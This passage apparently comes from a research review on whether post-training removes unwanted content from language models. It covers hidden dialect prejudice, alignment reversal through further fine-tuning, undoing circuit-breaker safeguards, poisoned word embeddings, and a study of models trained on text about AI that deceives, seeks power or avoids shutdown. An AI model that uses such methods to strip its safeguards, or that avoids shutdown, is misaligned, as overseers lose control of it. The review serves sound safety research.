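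The comparison used nine prompts, so it could have missed a moderate change in the hidden prejudice. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differed in more than human feedback. But the open stereotypes changed a great deal under the same conditions, so the contrast between open and hidden prejudice is convincing. Sun and colleagues later found a similar contrast in post-trained Llama models.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that RLHF did not remove the dialect prejudice because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If they are right, the prejudice survived more because of the choice of training data than because of any limit of RLHF, and suitable examples might reduce it.

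The study did not examine the models' internal vectors, but its results imply that at least part of the prejudice depends on the layers. The researchers tested eight features of AAE separately, and every one evoked stereotypes. One feature is the word "finna", whose embedding rows could carry an association of their own. Another is the omission of "is" or "are". A missing word has no token and therefore no embedding row, so the model can recognise the omission only by combining the surrounding words in its layers.

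### Drifting back towards pretraining

A model may also lose its post-training and return to its earlier behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and explain it by the amounts of data in the two stages. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so a worse fit to a dataset means worse compression. When a small amount of new training disturbs the model, the theory predicts that

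$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_1)\;\approx\;|\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_2)$$

up to a constant factor. Here $|\mathcal{D}_1|$ and $|\mathcal{D}_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and each $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the increase in the divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data should deteriorate about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

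The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data together. Real training happens in stages, with alignment data near the end, and a model's latest training can strongly influence its behaviour. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

Ji and colleagues tested the theory with SFT, not RLHF. They divided a dataset into three parts and saved a version of the model after training on each. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. They take this as evidence that models resist alignment, but part of the gap may arise because earlier versions write more predictable text. A model can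 reach a lower loss on such text without being any easier to return to its earlier behavior.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more of the desirable examples started with better scores, but those scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this theory from whole datasets to individual training examples.

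These results support the concern that alignment is easy to undo, but they don't clearly show that the models returned to their pretrained behaviour. The second round of fine-tuning taught unsafe or negative behaviour directly, so the models may have learned it from that data. Training on neutral text would better test whether they revert without being taught to.

Ji and colleagues measured losses and output scores but did not identify which layers were involved. If post-training never changed the embedding matrix, the old behaviour could return through changes in the layers alone, and the model would then use the same embeddings much as it did before.

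### Filtering the pretraining text

Developers can also try to keep unwanted content out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with technical knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter used a list of specialised terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main pretraining set. When they scored each possible answer to a question separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

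O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that uses small adapters to disrupt the internal vectors produced by harmful text. Both methods suppressed the knowledge in ordinary tests. However, further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained no relevant knowledge from it. The filtered models also remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers note that several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo other safeguards.

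This is better evidence that the knowledge is absent than a refusal or a low test score, because the researchers tried seriously to recover it. However, the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with such a passage in the prompt. The models also had no instruction tuning or RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering and preference training interact.

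O'Brien and colleagues did not investigate which parts of the network differ between a filtered and an unfiltered model, but the embedding matrix might be one of them. The filter removed documents that contained its listed terms, so a single-token term would have occurred much less often in training, and its row might resemble that of an under-trained token. Many technical terms, however, consist of several common tokens, whose rows the model would still learn from other text. For those terms, the knowledge that the filtered model lacks would have to be missing mostly from its layers.

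### Adding text about AI systems

Filtering is less clearly useful when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to text about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

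The researchers tested the models with 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable choice. They wrote the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these and held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect generalised. The table shows how often the base models made the unacceptable choice.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
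| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining made the unacceptable choice in 34% of the matched scenarios, compared with 9% for the model with extra text about well-behaved AI. The benefit of the added text therefore survived post-training, although in some settings post-training slightly increased the error rate of models with this text. Tice and colleagues attribute this increase to safety data that dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, not with AI systems escaping control.

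The extra text about badly behaved AI had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on it throughout pretraining made fewer unacceptable choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that frequent bad behaviour early in training may be easier for post-training to target. But when they added such text only near the end of pretraining, the resulting increase in unacceptable choices could last through SFT and DPO. They trained each version only once, so random variation may account for some of these differences. The models also chose between two short options, which may not predict what they would do in a long task.

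The study has no reinforcement learning stage and leaves internal analysis to future work. It therefore shows that pretraining can influence behaviour after DPO, but not whether that influence passes through the embeddings.

### Why some toxic text may help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a possible reason why exposure to bad examples could help. They suggest that a model with little toxic text in its training represents toxicity in almost the same direction as unrelated concepts. An attempt to suppress toxicity would then damage those concepts too. They measure this entanglement as

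$$E_i = \max_{j\ne i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. Suppose toxicity has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and medical language has the direction (1, 0). Their dot product is 0.6, so subtracting one unit of toxicity also removes 0.6 units of medical language. If toxicity had the direction (0.1, 0.995), the same subtraction would remove only 0.1 units.

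Li and colleagues first tested the idea on tiny transformers that had to represent 12 patterns in only four dimensions. The more often a rare pattern occurred in the training data, the less entangled it became. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, depending on the model.

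The researchers trained probes on the attention heads in every layer to distinguish toxic from harmless text. With 25% forum text, the average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher than with none (95% confidence interval). The average gain was small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and those heads are the most useful for controlling the model's output. Of the 50 output-head rows closest to the most accurate direction in the residual stream, about 11 belonged to toxic words, compared with about 6 in the model without forum text.

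They then tried to reduce toxicity by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads as the model wrote. Models trained on more forum text were more toxic without this steering, but with it, toxicity fell as the share of forum text rose to a moderate level, then increased again. The main experiment used steering, not RLHF, so it supports the idea that toxicity can become easier to control but doesn't show how much RLHF would benefit from toxic training text.

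Li and colleagues came closest to locating the relevant information because they examined the network layer by layer. But they did not probe the input embeddings, and the model may first represent toxicity somewhere other than in a head that can detect it. They also probed only base models, so their results don't show what remains after post-training.

The result seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where less exposure made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, such as details of laboratory methods, but works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. They cite Maini and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on text without toxic material and then given safety training were sometimes easier to attack. The hypothesis would explain why removing a fact from the training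 text can make a model safer, while removing every example of an insult can make it worse at recognising insults.

### Finding where the surviving content is

*Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), cited by Zhang and colleagues, explores how vulnerable embedding layers are to planted behaviour. Such attacks can show that an embedding matrix is able to carry unwanted behaviour, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining puts unwanted associations there, because an attacker can choose where to make a change.

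The product preferences from Zhang and colleagues' experiment would allow a more relevant test. The researchers chose the preferred product in each pair at random, so nothing else about the names should predict the choice. If a probe could identify the preferred products in pairs it was not trained on, using their embedding rows alone, the rows would have to contain some information about the planted preference. A clean model would provide a control. Running the test before SFT and after DPO would show whether post-training had weakened that information. With only 50 product pairs, the test could miss a small effect, and names made of several tokens would complicate it.

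Researchers could use the models from *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether differences in the embedding matrix cause a model to make unacceptable choices. Some versions have the same pretraining up to a late stage and differ only in the text about AI that they saw afterwards, so their embedding matrices should still use nearly the same coordinates, unlike those of two models trained separately from scratch. Researchers could copy the matrix from a version trained on ordinary text into one that had seen extra text about badly behaved AI. If the second model still made unacceptable choices at the same rate, the difference between the matrices would not be necessary for that behaviour. Copying the matrix in the opposite direction would test whether the difference is enough to cause it.

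Either swap could damage the model's general abilities, so the researchers would also have to test it on unrelated tasks. They could then repeat the experiment with the first few layers, adding one layer at a time. Doing this before and after post-training would show whether the content had stayed in the same place or the model had come to rely on a different part of the network to produce the same behaviour.
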